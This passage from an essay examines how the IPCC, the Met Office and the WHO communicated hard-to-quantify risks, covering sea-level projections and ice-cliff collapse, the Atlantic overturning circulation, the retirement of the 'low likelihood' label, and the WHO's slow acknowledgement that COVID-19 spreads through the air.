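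Several newspapers and commentators read the result as a retreat by the IPCC. Canada's National Post was one of the first, on 3 February, the day after the summary came out, according to *How High Will the Waters Rise?* (2007), an article on Climate and Capitalism, a campaign site hostile to the newspaper. Other reports gave the new maximum as 43 centimetres, but that was the midpoint for the highest scenario in an earlier draft. Dana Joel Gattuso complained that the media had ignored the "good news" on sea levels in *March of the Lemmings* (2007), a commentary for an American policy group.

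Publishing the full report months after the summary made the problem worse. Van den Broeke thought few policy makers would read any of the report by then, and that the IPCC should have published both together. Some official users did keep the caveat. *Future Sea Level Changes*, a web page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explained that the top of the range would be 0.48 to 0.79 metres if ice flow increased with temperature, and that nobody could set an upper limit.

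### The critics and the authors

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, made the most alarming case against the IPCC's numbers in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). He argued that ice loss feeds on itself, so a linear projection makes little sense. As an illustration, he supposed that the ice sheets added 1 centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that this amount doubled every ten years, which gives a total of about 5 metres by 2095. He admitted that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time. With a doubling time of twenty years, the same start gives only about half a metre by 2095. But his criticism of how the IPCC presented its projections does not depend on the 5-metre figure. He thought that giving exact figures for one part of the problem, and none for the part that mattered most, would predictably lead the public to expect a moderate rise.

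Rahmstorf argued more modestly that a risk assessment had to consider a wider range. He thought a rise of more than a metre was possible, though he did not predict a higher rise than the IPCC. RealClimate (2010), the blog he writes for, later published a way to reach such a figure. It added 15 centimetres for greater warming and 5 for the years the projection left out to a starting figure of 59, then raised the sum by half because models had underestimated the past rise, for a total of 119 centimetres. The last step is weak because it assumes that whatever the models missed between 1961 and 2003 will grow in proportion to the rest of the rise, and the IPCC authors thought the models matched the more recent years, 1993–2003, reasonably well.

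Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues published a further criticism in 2007. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) groups it with several similar criticisms that the IPCC had set a poor precedent, given too little weight to evidence that did not come from models, and understated the likely rise in sea level. Oppenheimer co-authored that paper, so its summary of his views is not independent.

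The IPCC authors had a reasonable defence for not extrapolating. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and lead author, said that many people had wanted them to, but that they had refused because "we don't know enough to give an answer". New findings soon showed that one of the Greenland glaciers that had sped up had slowed down again, which seemed to support him. Hansen replied, correctly, that one glacier's fluctuation is little evidence about a whole ice sheet, but the slowdown does show how risky it would have been to extrapolate from ten years of data. In later interviews Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon, the ozone chemist who was by then an editor of the IPCC volume, defended the decision as the best judgement possible with the information they had.

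Brysse and colleagues write that the IPCC authors could have used the flawed models and explained the flaws, presented several rough estimates side by side, or called their range a probable lower bound. The IPCC authors considered the rough estimates but rejected them, partly because the papers had not yet passed peer review. The IPCC's rules made this hard to avoid. Calling the range a lower bound would have gone slightly too far, since the extra flow might have faded. But the authors had enough evidence to state that ice flow was more likely to push the total up than down, and had printed the figures for it in their own chapter.

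### Why consensus panels leave out extremes

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed participants and read IPCC documents to find out how the 2001 consensus broke down. They found that new observations were the main cause, but that the way the IPCC chose its authors and divided them into groups made the uncertainty look worse. In the passages quoted by the climatologist Judith Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, no interviewee mentioned pressure to agree. Curry saw no misconduct. She blamed overconfidence in 2001 and a failure in 2007 to tell readers openly that the experts had become less certain. This seems the fairest diagnosis of the two reports together.

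One explanation for the missing extremes is the search for consensus. Brysse and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Anthony Patt, among others, for the finding that consensus processes tend to obscure the likelihood of extreme outcomes. Ten experts may all accept a rise of 40 centimetres as plausible but disagree completely about 2 metres, so a text that needs everyone's agreement includes only the lower figure. But consensus does not always have this effect. In the same 2007 assessment, the group that dealt with impacts (Working Group II) worked under the same rules as the physical scientists, yet published a range of views on how fast the ice sheets could disappear, from over a few thousand years to fast enough to raise sea level by as much as 1 metre per century.

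Hansen proposed "scientific reticence" as the explanation instead. He argued that scientists are more afraid of being accused of crying wolf than of keeping quiet, and that journals and funders reward caution. His evidence came largely from his own experience. After he published a paper on likely warming in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research and criticised the paper. It seemed to him that scientists who called Mercer alarmist were treated as more authoritative. A lawyer asked him in court to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century. He could not name one on the spot, although colleagues had told him privately that they were deeply concerned. These stories make reticence plausible, but Hansen conceded that he saw no way to prove it. He also wrote that "reticence is fine for the IPCC" and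 suggested that the US National Academy of Sciences carry out a separate study of the ice sheets, in the tradition of earlier reports on global warming.

Brysse and colleagues went further and argued that the error runs in one direction, toward understatement. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". Because scientists value restraint, they ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic conclusion than a dull one. Their evidence comes partly from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that both had played down the more extreme possibilities. They also describe how, in 1992, NASA scientists warned of a possible ozone hole over the Arctic, but the winter turned mild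 and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until there was "a complete story to tell".

The rest of their evidence comes from comparing past projections with what happened. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year for the first years, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. However, one of the studies they cite found that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had projected too much warming and too much sea-level rise. They also report that the IPCC's statements on hurricanes were, if anything, a little stronger than those of a later expert group. More fundamentally, a model that lacks a process which mostly removes ice will tend to project too little sea-level rise, whether or not its builders are cautious, so underestimates of sea level are weak evidence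 about scientists' temperament. The interviews are better evidence because they concern what people believed and did not publish, but they rely on the recollections of a small number of people.

The 2007 decision only partly fits the theory of least drama. As Brysse and colleagues point out, the IPCC chose the least alarming of the available presentations. But it also dropped the reassuring "very unlikely" of 2001, which scientists who wanted only to avoid drama would probably have kept.

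### What has happened to the ice since

IEMA's *Sea Level on the Rise* (2007) reported a review in the journal Science that found sea level from 1990 to 2006 had risen above the central path of the IPCC's model projections. This gap is weaker evidence about ice than it might seem. *Sea Level on the Rise* put natural variation from decade to decade at about 1 millimetre a year, which is most of the gap. Part of the rest came from the ocean, which had taken up more heat than earlier calculations showed.

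Direct observation of the glaciers is better evidence. In *Ice hockey* (2013), Eric Steig described the large outlet glaciers of West Antarctica as accelerating and put the ice sheet's share of current sea-level rise at about 10%. The sea was rising by a little over 3 millimetres a year, so the ice sheet contributed about a third of a millimetre a year, far below the 10 millimetres a year that the experts of 2001 had defined as a collapse. A year later, two research groups concluded that the collapse of large parts of the ice sheet had probably begun and was almost certainly unstoppable. According to the New York Times report reproduced in thinc.blog's *Extra* (2014), they expected sea-level rise to stay fairly slow for at least another century and then speed up sharply.

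These findings contradict the IPCC's 2001 reasoning more than its conclusion. Glaciers can change speed within a few years, which modellers at the time assumed was impossible, but a sudden loss of ice before 2100 could still be as unlikely as the IPCC thought. Researchers still disagree about the fastest mechanisms. In 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and his co-authors found that West Antarctica may not be vulnerable this century to ice-cliff collapse, in which tall cliffs of ice break under their own weight. They still expect Thwaites Glacier to retreat unstably over the coming centuries (*Modeling study finds highest prediction of sea-level rise unlikely*, 2024).

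## How the IPCC has reported unquantified climate risks since 2007

After 2007 the IPCC still could not put a probability on a rapid loss of Antarctic ice, but it changed how it reported the risk. The 2007 warning was easy to miss because it was mostly outside the sea-level table. In 2013, 2019 and 2021 the IPCC placed the warning closer to the numbers, and by 2021 it published a separate range for the ice loss it could not quantify with confidence.

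Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, traced these choices through the regional reports and planning rules that depend on the IPCC. All of them had taken part in the IPCC's work, so they are partly judging their own decisions. They distinguish uncertainty that a single probability distribution can express from what they call ambiguity, a form of deep uncertainty in which reasonable analysts draw different distributions, or none, from the same facts.

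### The caveat of 2013

By 2013 the IPCC judged that ice models had improved enough to support a likely range for sea-level rise again. Its Fifth Assessment Report gave a range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 for the highest emissions. The report stated that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could push the rise well above this range, and it gave medium confidence that the extra rise would not exceed "several tenths of a meter". This was more useful to planners than the 2007 wording because it gave them a rough size. The report also repeated the statement in the chapter, the chapter's table and the table in the summary for policymakers.

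That table used "likely" in an unusual way, for a range that covered 90% of the model results. The authors had checked how strongly the same models warmed as carbon dioxide rose, and other evidence supported the spread in that warming only as a likely range. They therefore downgraded the sea-level range too, to indicate roughly a one-in-three chance of an outcome outside it. They mentioned the downgrading in a footnote and explained its meaning in a later letter to the journal Science.

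Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the IPCC's 2013 numbers without an IPCC author on the team. Four treated the range as having a 90% probability, one used the standard definition of at least 66%, and none used the meaning the IPCC authors had intended. If the remaining probability is split evenly above and below the range, an engineer who assumed 90% would have put the chance of exceeding the top figure at 5%, when the IPCC authors meant about 17%.

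The caveat about Antarctica had little more effect. Four of the five assessments tried to allow for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason. The other three presumably drew directly on the research. Five reports are a small sample, but they suggest that even a caveat printed in the right table can fail to reach specialists.

Meanwhile, local panels in the United States tried other layouts. Maryland's experts had much higher projections from a new ice model. They put these in a table in an early draft, but moved them to the text underneath because they worried that readers would not see how much less certain these projections were. California's 2017 assessment listed an extreme scenario, called H++, alongside its ordinary projections and gave it no probability. A year later, state officials reproduced the projections in their planning guidance and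 drew boxes around the columns they wanted people to use. They recommended H++ for decisions with extremely high aversion to risk. This comparison favours California's layout, because officials could only highlight figures that were already in the table.

### Advice for cautious planners in 2019

The IPCC's *Special Report on the Ocean and Cryosphere in a Changing Climate* updated the Antarctic contribution to its sea-level projections, raising the top of the likely range for the highest-emissions scenario to 1.1 metres by 2100. It also corrected the definition of "likely range", which now ran from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, leaving about a one-in-six chance of a higher rise. The report described the ice sheet's evolution after 2100 as deeply uncertain because the models did not represent some of the physics realistically. Its main chart still extended to 2300, with fainter shading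 after 2100 and separate bars for an expert elicitation.

For the first time, the report also advised people on which figures to use. Someone planning an investment that is easy to change later could use the likely range. Those deciding on critical infrastructure should also consider higher figures, including results from less certain methods such as expert elicitation. The guidance on using the figures therefore took an unquantified risk into account, and planners no longer had to guess whether the IPCC considered the higher figures relevant.

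### Two ranges and a storyline in 2021

For the 2021 report the authors calculated total sea-level rise in several ways that differed in their treatment of the ice sheets. Two of the methods drew on large comparisons of ice-sheet models. Another used a single Antarctic model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, and another used probabilities from an expert elicitation. The authors then combined the results in a probability box, or p-box, as follows:

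1. Each method gives a full probability distribution for the rise by a certain year.
2. At each percentile, the box extends from the lowest value that any method gives to the highest. If one method puts the 83rd percentile at 80 centimetres and another at 1 metre, the box covers everything between them.
3. The reported range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd. Every method then agrees that there is at least a 66% chance of the true value lying inside.

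The width of the box shows how far the methods disagree. The authors built one box from the two comparisons of ice-sheet models and gave it medium confidence. They built a wider one from all the methods and gave it low confidence. For very high emissions, the results were:

| Range, in metres above the 1995–2014 average | 2100 | 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Main range (likely, medium confidence) | 0.63–1.01 | 0.98–1.88 |
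| Wider range (low confidence, no likelihood given) | 0.63–1.60 | 0.98–4.82 |

Both ranges have the same lower end, so the additional uncertainty raises only the upper end, by about 60 centimetres in 2100 and almost 3 metres in 2150. The summary for policymakers stated that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 could not be ruled out.

The summary's chart showed the wider range as a single dashed curve labelled as a storyline. In the storyline, which the chapter described, strong warming makes ice shelves disintegrate earlier than projected, instabilities set in abruptly around much of Antarctica, and Greenland loses ice faster both at its surface and through its glaciers. Together these could add more than a metre to sea-level rise by 2100. The curve is awkward because a storyline has no probability, yet this one follows the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence box. Readers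 who learn that might conclude that the chance of exceeding the curve is 17%, a claim the authors declined to make.

A larger gap is that the literature supported low-confidence ranges only for low and very high emissions, while current policies lead to emissions between the two. Kopp and colleagues call this a notable limitation. The poorly understood processes seem to add relatively little under low emissions, but nobody could say, even with low confidence, at what level of emissions they become important. A city that plans for the most plausible future therefore has the main range but not the wider, low-confidence one.

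The report also showed when the sea would pass certain levels, from half a metre to 2 metres. This is useful to a port that knows the height at which its quay floods. For the lower levels, the main uncertainty is the date.

### Ice cliffs that break under their own weight

The most disputed ingredient of the wider range is marine ice-cliff instability. Glaciologists knew already that a glacier can speed up and retreat once it loses its ice shelf. Here the ice breaks instead of flowing:

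1. An ice shelf disintegrates, and the glacier behind it now ends in a cliff standing in the sea.
2. Water pushes back against the submerged part of the cliff, but only air pushes against the part above. The higher the cliff rises above the water, the greater the stress inside it.
3. At a height of roughly 100 metres, the stress may exceed the strength of the ice, and the front breaks off.
4. Under much of West Antarctica the bed slopes downwards inland, so the ice further back is thicker. The next cliff is taller than the last and breaks as well.
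5. The retreat continues until the front reaches shallower ground, or until floating debris or a new ice shelf props it up.

Robert DeConto and David Pollard made the idea prominent in 2016 by adding cliff collapse, along with meltwater that splits ice shelves, to an Antarctic model. They found that Antarctica alone could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100 if emissions stayed very high. Their main evidence was that the sea stood several metres higher than today in warm periods about 125,000 and 3 million years ago. Their earlier model had not produced enough ice loss to explain this, but the model with collapsing cliffs did. Glaciers today do not end in cliffs much taller than 100 metres, which also seemed to support the idea. In 2017 another group argued that icebergs from collapsing cliffs could explain the shape of iceberg grooves cut into the seabed off Pine Island Glacier about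 12,000 years ago.

In 2019, Tamsin Edwards and her co-authors reanalysed the 2016 simulations and showed that versions without cliff collapse also matched the ancient sea levels, because the evidence for those levels is so imprecise. This removed the main reason for thinking that cliff collapse must occur, but didn't rule it out. In the same year, Fiona Clerc and others calculated that a cliff of about 100 metres would fail only if its ice shelf vanished very quickly. If the shelf disappears more slowly, the ice has time to deform, and much taller cliffs can survive. DeConto's group published a revised model in 2021, in which Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions fell to about a third of a metre.

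Mathieu Morlighem and his co-authors tested the idea most directly in 2024. DeConto and Pollard had used a single model with a simple rule for how fast cliffs collapse. Morlighem's group took a rule from detailed simulations of breaking ice, put it into three ice-sheet models and removed the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier. Cliff collapse did not drive the glacier back this century in any of the models. They then forced the glacier into deeper water to expose a taller cliff, and found that the ice thinned and sped up so much that the cliff stabilised. Their result covers only Thwaites, the part of West Antarctica that worries glaciologists most. Cliff collapse now looks considerably less likely to matter before 2100 than it did in 2016, but the question is still open for later centuries.

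### Did the low-confidence label limit the damage?

The IPCC included ice-cliff collapse, a threat pathway for which the evidence later weakened. If it had added the metre of sea level rise projected in 2016 to its main range, it would have had to lower the top of that range within a few years, and critics could fairly have complained. Because the IPCC reported cliff collapse in a separate range, the newer studies do not change the main range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres.

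This approach worked less well within the wider range, where the published table merges the cliff model with the expert elicitation. A reader who stops trusting the cliff model cannot tell from the table how much to subtract. The difference is largest in the far future. For 2300 under very high emissions, the cliff model gives 9.5 to 16.2 metres of sea level rise and the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3, so one disputed model more than doubles the top figure. The elicitation is not a fully independent check, because the experts knew about the cliff hypothesis when they answered. A separate line for each method would have made the range easier to correct.

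It is harder to establish how planners used the high figures. In 2017 a US government task force raised its highest plausible sea-level scenario to 2.5 metres by 2100, partly because of the new Antarctic results. California and New York City based their extreme scenarios on that figure. After the 2021 report, the task force lowered it to 2.0 metres, and California dropped H++ from its guidance in 2024. Both corrections were easy because neither government had presented the figure as a forecast. But some projects may have been built higher or refused a permit in the meantime, and nobody seems to have counted them.

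Kopp and colleagues say research is needed to determine whether the 2021 presentation works. The evidence so far suggests that the label kept a hypothesis that was losing support from affecting the IPCC's main projection, and there is no sign that including the hypothesis did serious harm. The obvious danger is a headline that gives a figure of 5 metres by 2150 without mentioning that it depends on very high emissions and disputed physics.

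### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The IPCC has not applied its sea-level method to every poorly understood threat. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water northwards near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink and flows back south at depth. The heat it releases helps to keep north-western Europe mild.

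The circulation could weaken itself. Rain and melting ice make the northern water fresher and therefore lighter, so less of it sinks. The weaker current then brings less salt from the south, which makes the northern water fresher still. Beyond some threshold, this feedback could carry the circulation into a much weaker state even if the warming stopped.

In 2019 the IPCC judged a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation before 2100 very unlikely, with medium confidence. It judged a collapse by 2300 about as likely as not under high emissions. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that the circulation would weaken this century and had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

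The change in wording matters because a government cannot tell from it whether the IPCC had become more worried. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%, but "medium confidence that it will not collapse" gives no probability. The IPCC had reasons to be less sure. It knew that the models might be too stable and that most of them left out meltwater from Greenland. But it gave no separate low-confidence estimate like the one it gave for sea level.

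Many climate models may get the salt feedback in the Atlantic overturning wrong. Measurements at the southern edge of the Atlantic suggest that the overturning carries fresh water out of the basin. If it slowed, fresh water would build up in the Atlantic and slow it further. In these models the overturning brings fresh water in, so a slowdown makes the Atlantic saltier, which tends to restore the current. The overturning in a model with this error could therefore withstand a disturbance that would push the real one past a tipping point.

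Several newer studies suggest a greater risk. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for growing fluctuations in sea-surface temperatures since 1870, which can signal that a system is close to tipping, and estimated in 2023 that a collapse could come around mid-century. René van Westen and his colleagues showed that tipping is not confined to simple models by slowly adding fresh water to a full climate model until its circulation collapsed, though this took far more fresh water than Greenland's melting supplies today. In 2025, Sybren Drijfhout and others found that in simulations run beyond 2100, the northern overturning often shut down in the following century when emissions were high.

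Other researchers find the circulation more robust. Maya Ben-Yami and her colleagues showed in 2024 that tipping dates predicted from historical records, like the Ditlevsens', are too sensitive to assumptions and gaps in the data to mean much. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and his colleagues tested 34 climate models with extreme greenhouse gas levels or large amounts of added fresh water. The circulation weakened in all of them but did not stop, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface and water had to sink somewhere to replace it. This physical explanation is considerably stronger evidence of resilience than the number of models alone. But if the models share a bias towards stability, using 34 of them does not remove it.

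Much of the disagreement is about timing. A circulation that continues until 2100 and shuts down in the following century would be consistent with both Baker's results and Drijfhout's. None of these studies shows that the IPCC's 2021 judgement was wrong, but they make it harder to call a collapse improbable without giving a period and an emissions level, both of which the 2019 Special Report on the Ocean and Cryosphere gave.

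### What is wrong with "low likelihood"

The 2021 report labelled both ice-sheet instability and extreme warming "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". The definition covered outcomes "whose probability of occurrence is low or not well known", which are two very different conditions. For climate sensitivity, the IPCC had a probability distribution and applied the label to values outside the very likely range, where the probability is low. It used the same label for rapid ice loss, for which it had no agreed distribution. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes the ice case more accurately, as a world of unknown likelihood.

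The label was still in use in 2026, when researchers working on Ireland's climate called an overturning collapse a "low-likelihood high-impact scenario" in a conference abstract in the EGU's *Opportunities and Challenges in the provision of National Climate Scenarios and Services*. In the same sentence, they remarked that a collapse may be more likely than people had assumed. *High‐Impact Low‐Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK* uses almost the same phrase and presents two sets of storyline-based scenarios, because risk assessors had few such scenarios to work with.

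In July 2026 Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, told its staff to stop using the old "low likelihood" label. Its *High Impact Climate Possibilities (HICP) glossary of terms, and guidance* (2026) replaces the label with "high-impact climate possibilities", defined as climate behaviour whose probability is hard to quantify but whose consequences would be particularly severe. The glossary explains that people had applied "low likelihood" to many outcomes whose likelihood was uncertain, unknown or possibly higher than the words implied. Staff should now state what scientists know about the likelihood of a particular outcome, together with the confidence level, or state that nothing is known.

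Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *An Up-HILL Battle*, a preprint by Met Office staff, describe the work behind the guidance. They first held workshops and interviews with British government officials, who often misread "low likelihood" or confused it with how soon something might happen or how sure scientists were, especially when discussing the Atlantic circulation. They then ran four focus groups with 29 colleagues. In one exercise, eight small teams had to match the scientific definitions of six terms with their dictionary definitions. No team matched more than four of the six. Only one matched the two definitions of "collapse", and none matched those of "shutdown".

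The scientific definitions were part of the problem. "Collapse" appears 79 times in the IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science, which never defines it. The card used an earlier Met Office definition, "a very weak state", and participants in every group objected to it. The glossary now advises against both "collapse" and "shutdown" and distinguishes four meanings people have given them, including crossing a tipping point (a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going) and a complete stop of the current. It also replaces "abrupt" with "self-accelerating change", because nearly everyone took "abrupt" to mean sudden, while scientists may use it for a change that lasts a century.

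The evidence is stronger for some of these changes than for others. The six terms in the focus groups did not include "low likelihood" or its replacement, so the case against the old label rests on the sessions with officials, which Macneill and colleagues describe as background rather than formal results. The participants in the matching exercise were volunteers from a weather service, and many were scientists, so the public might do worse. An umbrella term that doesn't mention likelihood could also hide that some outcomes, such as a very high climate sensitivity, are improbable, although the disclosure rule prevents this if people follow it.

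The advice on "collapse" is more doubtful. The Met Office reasonably objects that the word is imprecise, but it also argues that the word's emotional force is "counterproductive to inspiring or leveraging action". This second argument is about motivating people, and it could lead authors to describe a severe outcome too mildly. The phrase "loss of function" is also clearer to oceanographers than to farmers whose rain depends on the current.

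### What the seventh assessment has settled

The IPCC will give these threats more room in its next main report, which will have a chapter on tipping points. In 2022 Switzerland promoted a special report on "Climate Tipping Points and their Implications for Habitability and Resources", according to the Geneva Environment Network (2022), but the special report planned for this cycle is about cities. Experts drafted the main report's outline in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, and governments agreed it in Hangzhou in February 2025, according to the IPCC. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) calls the tipping points chapter the IPCC's first on the subject. It lists the definition of "tipping point" and the communication of uncertainty among the questions still open. The WCRP and the IPCC held a workshop on these questions in Paris in November 2025.

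Giving the subject its own chapter means that authors can no longer leave it out because it does not fit the outline, but it does not establish how they should grade what they find. According to the WMO's *WCRP and IPCC Join Forces on High-Impact Events*, the chapter's title refers to "abrupt changes" and "low-likelihood high-impact events", terms the Met Office now wants to retire. The Met Office's guidance does not bind the IPCC, and governments have already agreed the outline.

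It is less clear which rules on uncertainty the seventh assessment will follow. The existing guidance, by Mastrandrea and colleagues, dates from 2010. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) noted that critics had found the guidance inconsistently applied and the boundaries between its scales unclear. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, written by former IPCC authors in 2024, proposed a new note for the seventh cycle. The note would separate the description of what scientists know from advice on managing risks whose probability nobody can agree on. The IPCC's agreement on the outlines does not settle whether it will adopt this proposal.

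Some scientists think the world needs an answer sooner. In February 2026, experts led by a Met Office scientist wrote in Nature that there was no authoritative, up-to-date assessment of climate risks (University of Reading, *Update climate change risks list to avoid worst impacts*, 2026). The IPCC has proposed 2028 for its main reports, but governments have not agreed to the date. Outside experts could comment on the first draft of the physical science volume from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). Further rounds of review will follow, so its authors still have time to say which of their "low-likelihood" events have a known likelihood.

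## The World Health Organization and airborne spread of COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, announced on social media, without good evidence, that COVID-19 was not airborne. The ozone assessors in 1985 and the IPCC in 2007 had left processes they could not evaluate out of their estimates. The WHO instead declared that such a process did not occur. The WHO did not plainly call the virus airborne until December 2021.

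The WHO explained its reasoning in scientific briefs of a few pages. These serve the same purpose as an IPCC report, but the WHO wrote them within days or weeks, during an emergency, about a virus that had been unknown three months earlier. Some errors are forgivable under those conditions.

### Drops that fall and particles that float

People breathe out wet particles ranging from less than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) to about a millimetre across. In still air, a small particle's falling speed grows with the square of its diameter, so one half as wide takes four times as long to land. According to *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021), a history of the dispute, a 10-micron particle takes 10 minutes to fall 2 metres and a 1-micron particle takes 16 hours. A 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, roughly the height of a mouth, and a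 100-micron drop takes a few seconds.

The air in a room moves at several centimetres per second or more, while a 5-micron particle sinks at less than a millimetre per second, so the particle goes wherever the air goes. Breath also leaves the mouth as a warm, turbulent cloud that can carry larger particles for several metres.

A virus in these particles can reach another person when large drops land in the eyes, nose or mouth, when the person inhales smaller particles (aerosols), or when they touch a contaminated surface and then their face. Keeping a metre apart and washing hands works well against drops and touch. Protecting against inhalation requires fresh air and, at close quarters, a respirator, a mask that filters the air and seals against the face. Much of the dispute was about who should get a respirator.

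In its briefs the WHO treated particles larger than 5 to 10 microns as "droplets" that fall within about a metre, and only those under 5 microns as able to stay in the air. That boundary is too low by a factor of 20 in diameter, and therefore 8,000 in mass. In 1934 the engineer William Wells calculated that drops smaller than about 100 microns dry out before they reach the floor, leaving a light residue afloat. The figure of 5 came from studies of inhaled dust in the 1930s and 1940s, which suggested that only particles of 1 to 5 microns reach the deepest parts of the lungs, where tuberculosis starts. In the 1960s tuberculosis was the only important disease that doctors accepted as airborne, and Randall and colleagues think medical writers came to confuse the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. They traced citations backwards and found no document that makes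 the link openly, so this history is a plausible reconstruction, though the physical error is not in doubt.

### Why airborne spread is hard to prove

Most people who catch a respiratory disease have been close to someone who had it. Droplets and aerosol would both produce this pattern, because exhaled aerosol thins out with distance from the mouth, but doctors long took the pattern as a sign of droplets. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which American epidemiologists made military barracks less crowded. Illness fell, and they concluded that droplets were responsible because they had assumed that distance would make no difference to an airborne disease.

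To separate the two routes, investigators need people who shared air with a patient but never came near that patient, in a place where they could not have caught the disease from anyone else. Such cases are rare, and contact tracers who ask only about meetings within a metre or two will not find them. When people share a room with a patient and stay healthy, that is only weak evidence against airborne spread, because some infected people give off far more virus than others.

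The clearest proof that any disease spreads through the air took years to produce. In a study published in 1962, Wells and his colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three a month became infected. A second group received the same air after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria in it, and none fell ill.

By then most public health officials had regarded airborne infection as unimportant for decades. Jimenez and colleagues trace this view to Charles Chapin, an American health officer who wrote in 1910 that there was "no evidence" that airborne infection played an appreciable part in most common contagious diseases, and concluded that doctors could discard it as a working hypothesis. He also had a practical motive, since he found it impossible to teach people to avoid contact while they believed that the air was infecting them. Specialists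 did not widely accept until the 1980s that measles and chickenpox are extremely contagious through the air.

Jimenez, Marr and several of their co-authors were leading critics of the WHO during the pandemic, and their history reads like a one-sided argument against the organization. But the tuberculosis experiment and Chapin's words are on record regardless of who cites them.

### From "not reported" to "NOT airborne"

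On 23 March 2020 the WHO's director for South-East Asia said that airborne spread "has not been reported for COVID-19", according to M3 India. She was answering claims on social media, but Chinese authorities had also raised the possibility of aerosol spread after long exposure in closed rooms. Her wording was accurate, at least as a description of the reports the WHO had.

Five days later the WHO posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" (reproduced in TheCable, 2020). In the attached graphic, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) later published as evidence, the WHO described the droplets as "too heavy to hang in the air" but also warned that anyone within a metre of a patient could catch the disease by breathing in the virus. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a particle light enough to inhale will float for at least a while.

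The post and the brief behind it appeared within three days of each other, but the brief was more careful. The 27 March version of WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020) said that the virus spreads through droplets and contact. Two days later, WHO changed this to "primarily" through those routes, without mentioning the change in its note on what was new. The brief also said that airborne spread might occur during procedures such as putting a patient on a ventilator, and it acknowledged that the American and European disease-control agencies were already recommending airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients.

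The WHO's main evidence against wider airborne spread was an analysis of 75,465 cases in China in which such spread "was not reported". These were all the cases China had counted by 20 February, and nobody had investigated how each person caught the virus. In April the Philippine fact-checkers VERA Files (2020) presented this absence of reports as a finding about the patients. They told readers that none of the more than 75,400 cases analysed had indicated airborne spread, and that President Duterte's claim that the virus was airborne needed context.

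A lack of reports of airborne spread is strong evidence against it only if investigators would probably have detected it. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that airborne spread matters. If no reports appear, that estimate should fall to about 9% if investigators would have detected such spread nine times out of ten, but only to about 47% if they would have detected it one time in ten. These detection rates are invented, but investigators in early 2020 were looking for close contacts, so their detection rate was surely nearer the second. The WHO therefore had almost no evidence either way about airborne spread in ordinary settings.

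### The appeal of 239 scientists and the WHO's replies

On 6 July 2020 the aerosol scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, an appeal to the WHO and other health bodies supported by 239 scientists in 32 countries. They argued that other respiratory viruses spread in small particles and that there was "every reason to expect" the same of this one (Milton and Morawska, 2020). The appeal's phrase "beyond any reasonable doubt", quoted in FOX6's *WHO acknowledges 'emerging evidence' that coronavirus can spread through the air*, referred only to the finding that people exhale viruses in droplets small enough to stay aloft, although the appeal is sometimes remembered as claiming proof of airborne transmission.

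The WHO's technical lead for infection control, Benedetta Allegranzi, replied the next day. Global News reported that she said evidence was emerging but was not definitive. Bizcommunity quoted her as adding that airborne spread in crowded, closed and poorly ventilated places "cannot be ruled out". It could not be ruled out in March either, which contradicts the post.

The position then moved as follows:

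- **9 July 2020.** In a new brief, WHO's *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), the agency accepted that aerosol spread might occur in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but kept droplets as the main route and 5 microns as the boundary.
- **Late 2020.** The WHO began to promote ventilation, which makes little sense against drops that fall within a metre. Jimenez and colleagues note that it gave no explanation.
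- **30 April 2021.** It acknowledged on its website that aerosols were important, still without the word "airborne".
- **23 December 2021.** It edited the page again to include "long-range airborne transmission" in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms. Lewis (2022), in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*, describes this as a quiet edit.

The WHO had used capitals in its original post to claim that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it made the correction on a web page, so a hospital manager who had read the post would have had to notice the change unaided. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention followed a similar path. In September 2020 it posted a statement accepting airborne spread, then took it down three days later.

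### What outbreaks and experiments showed

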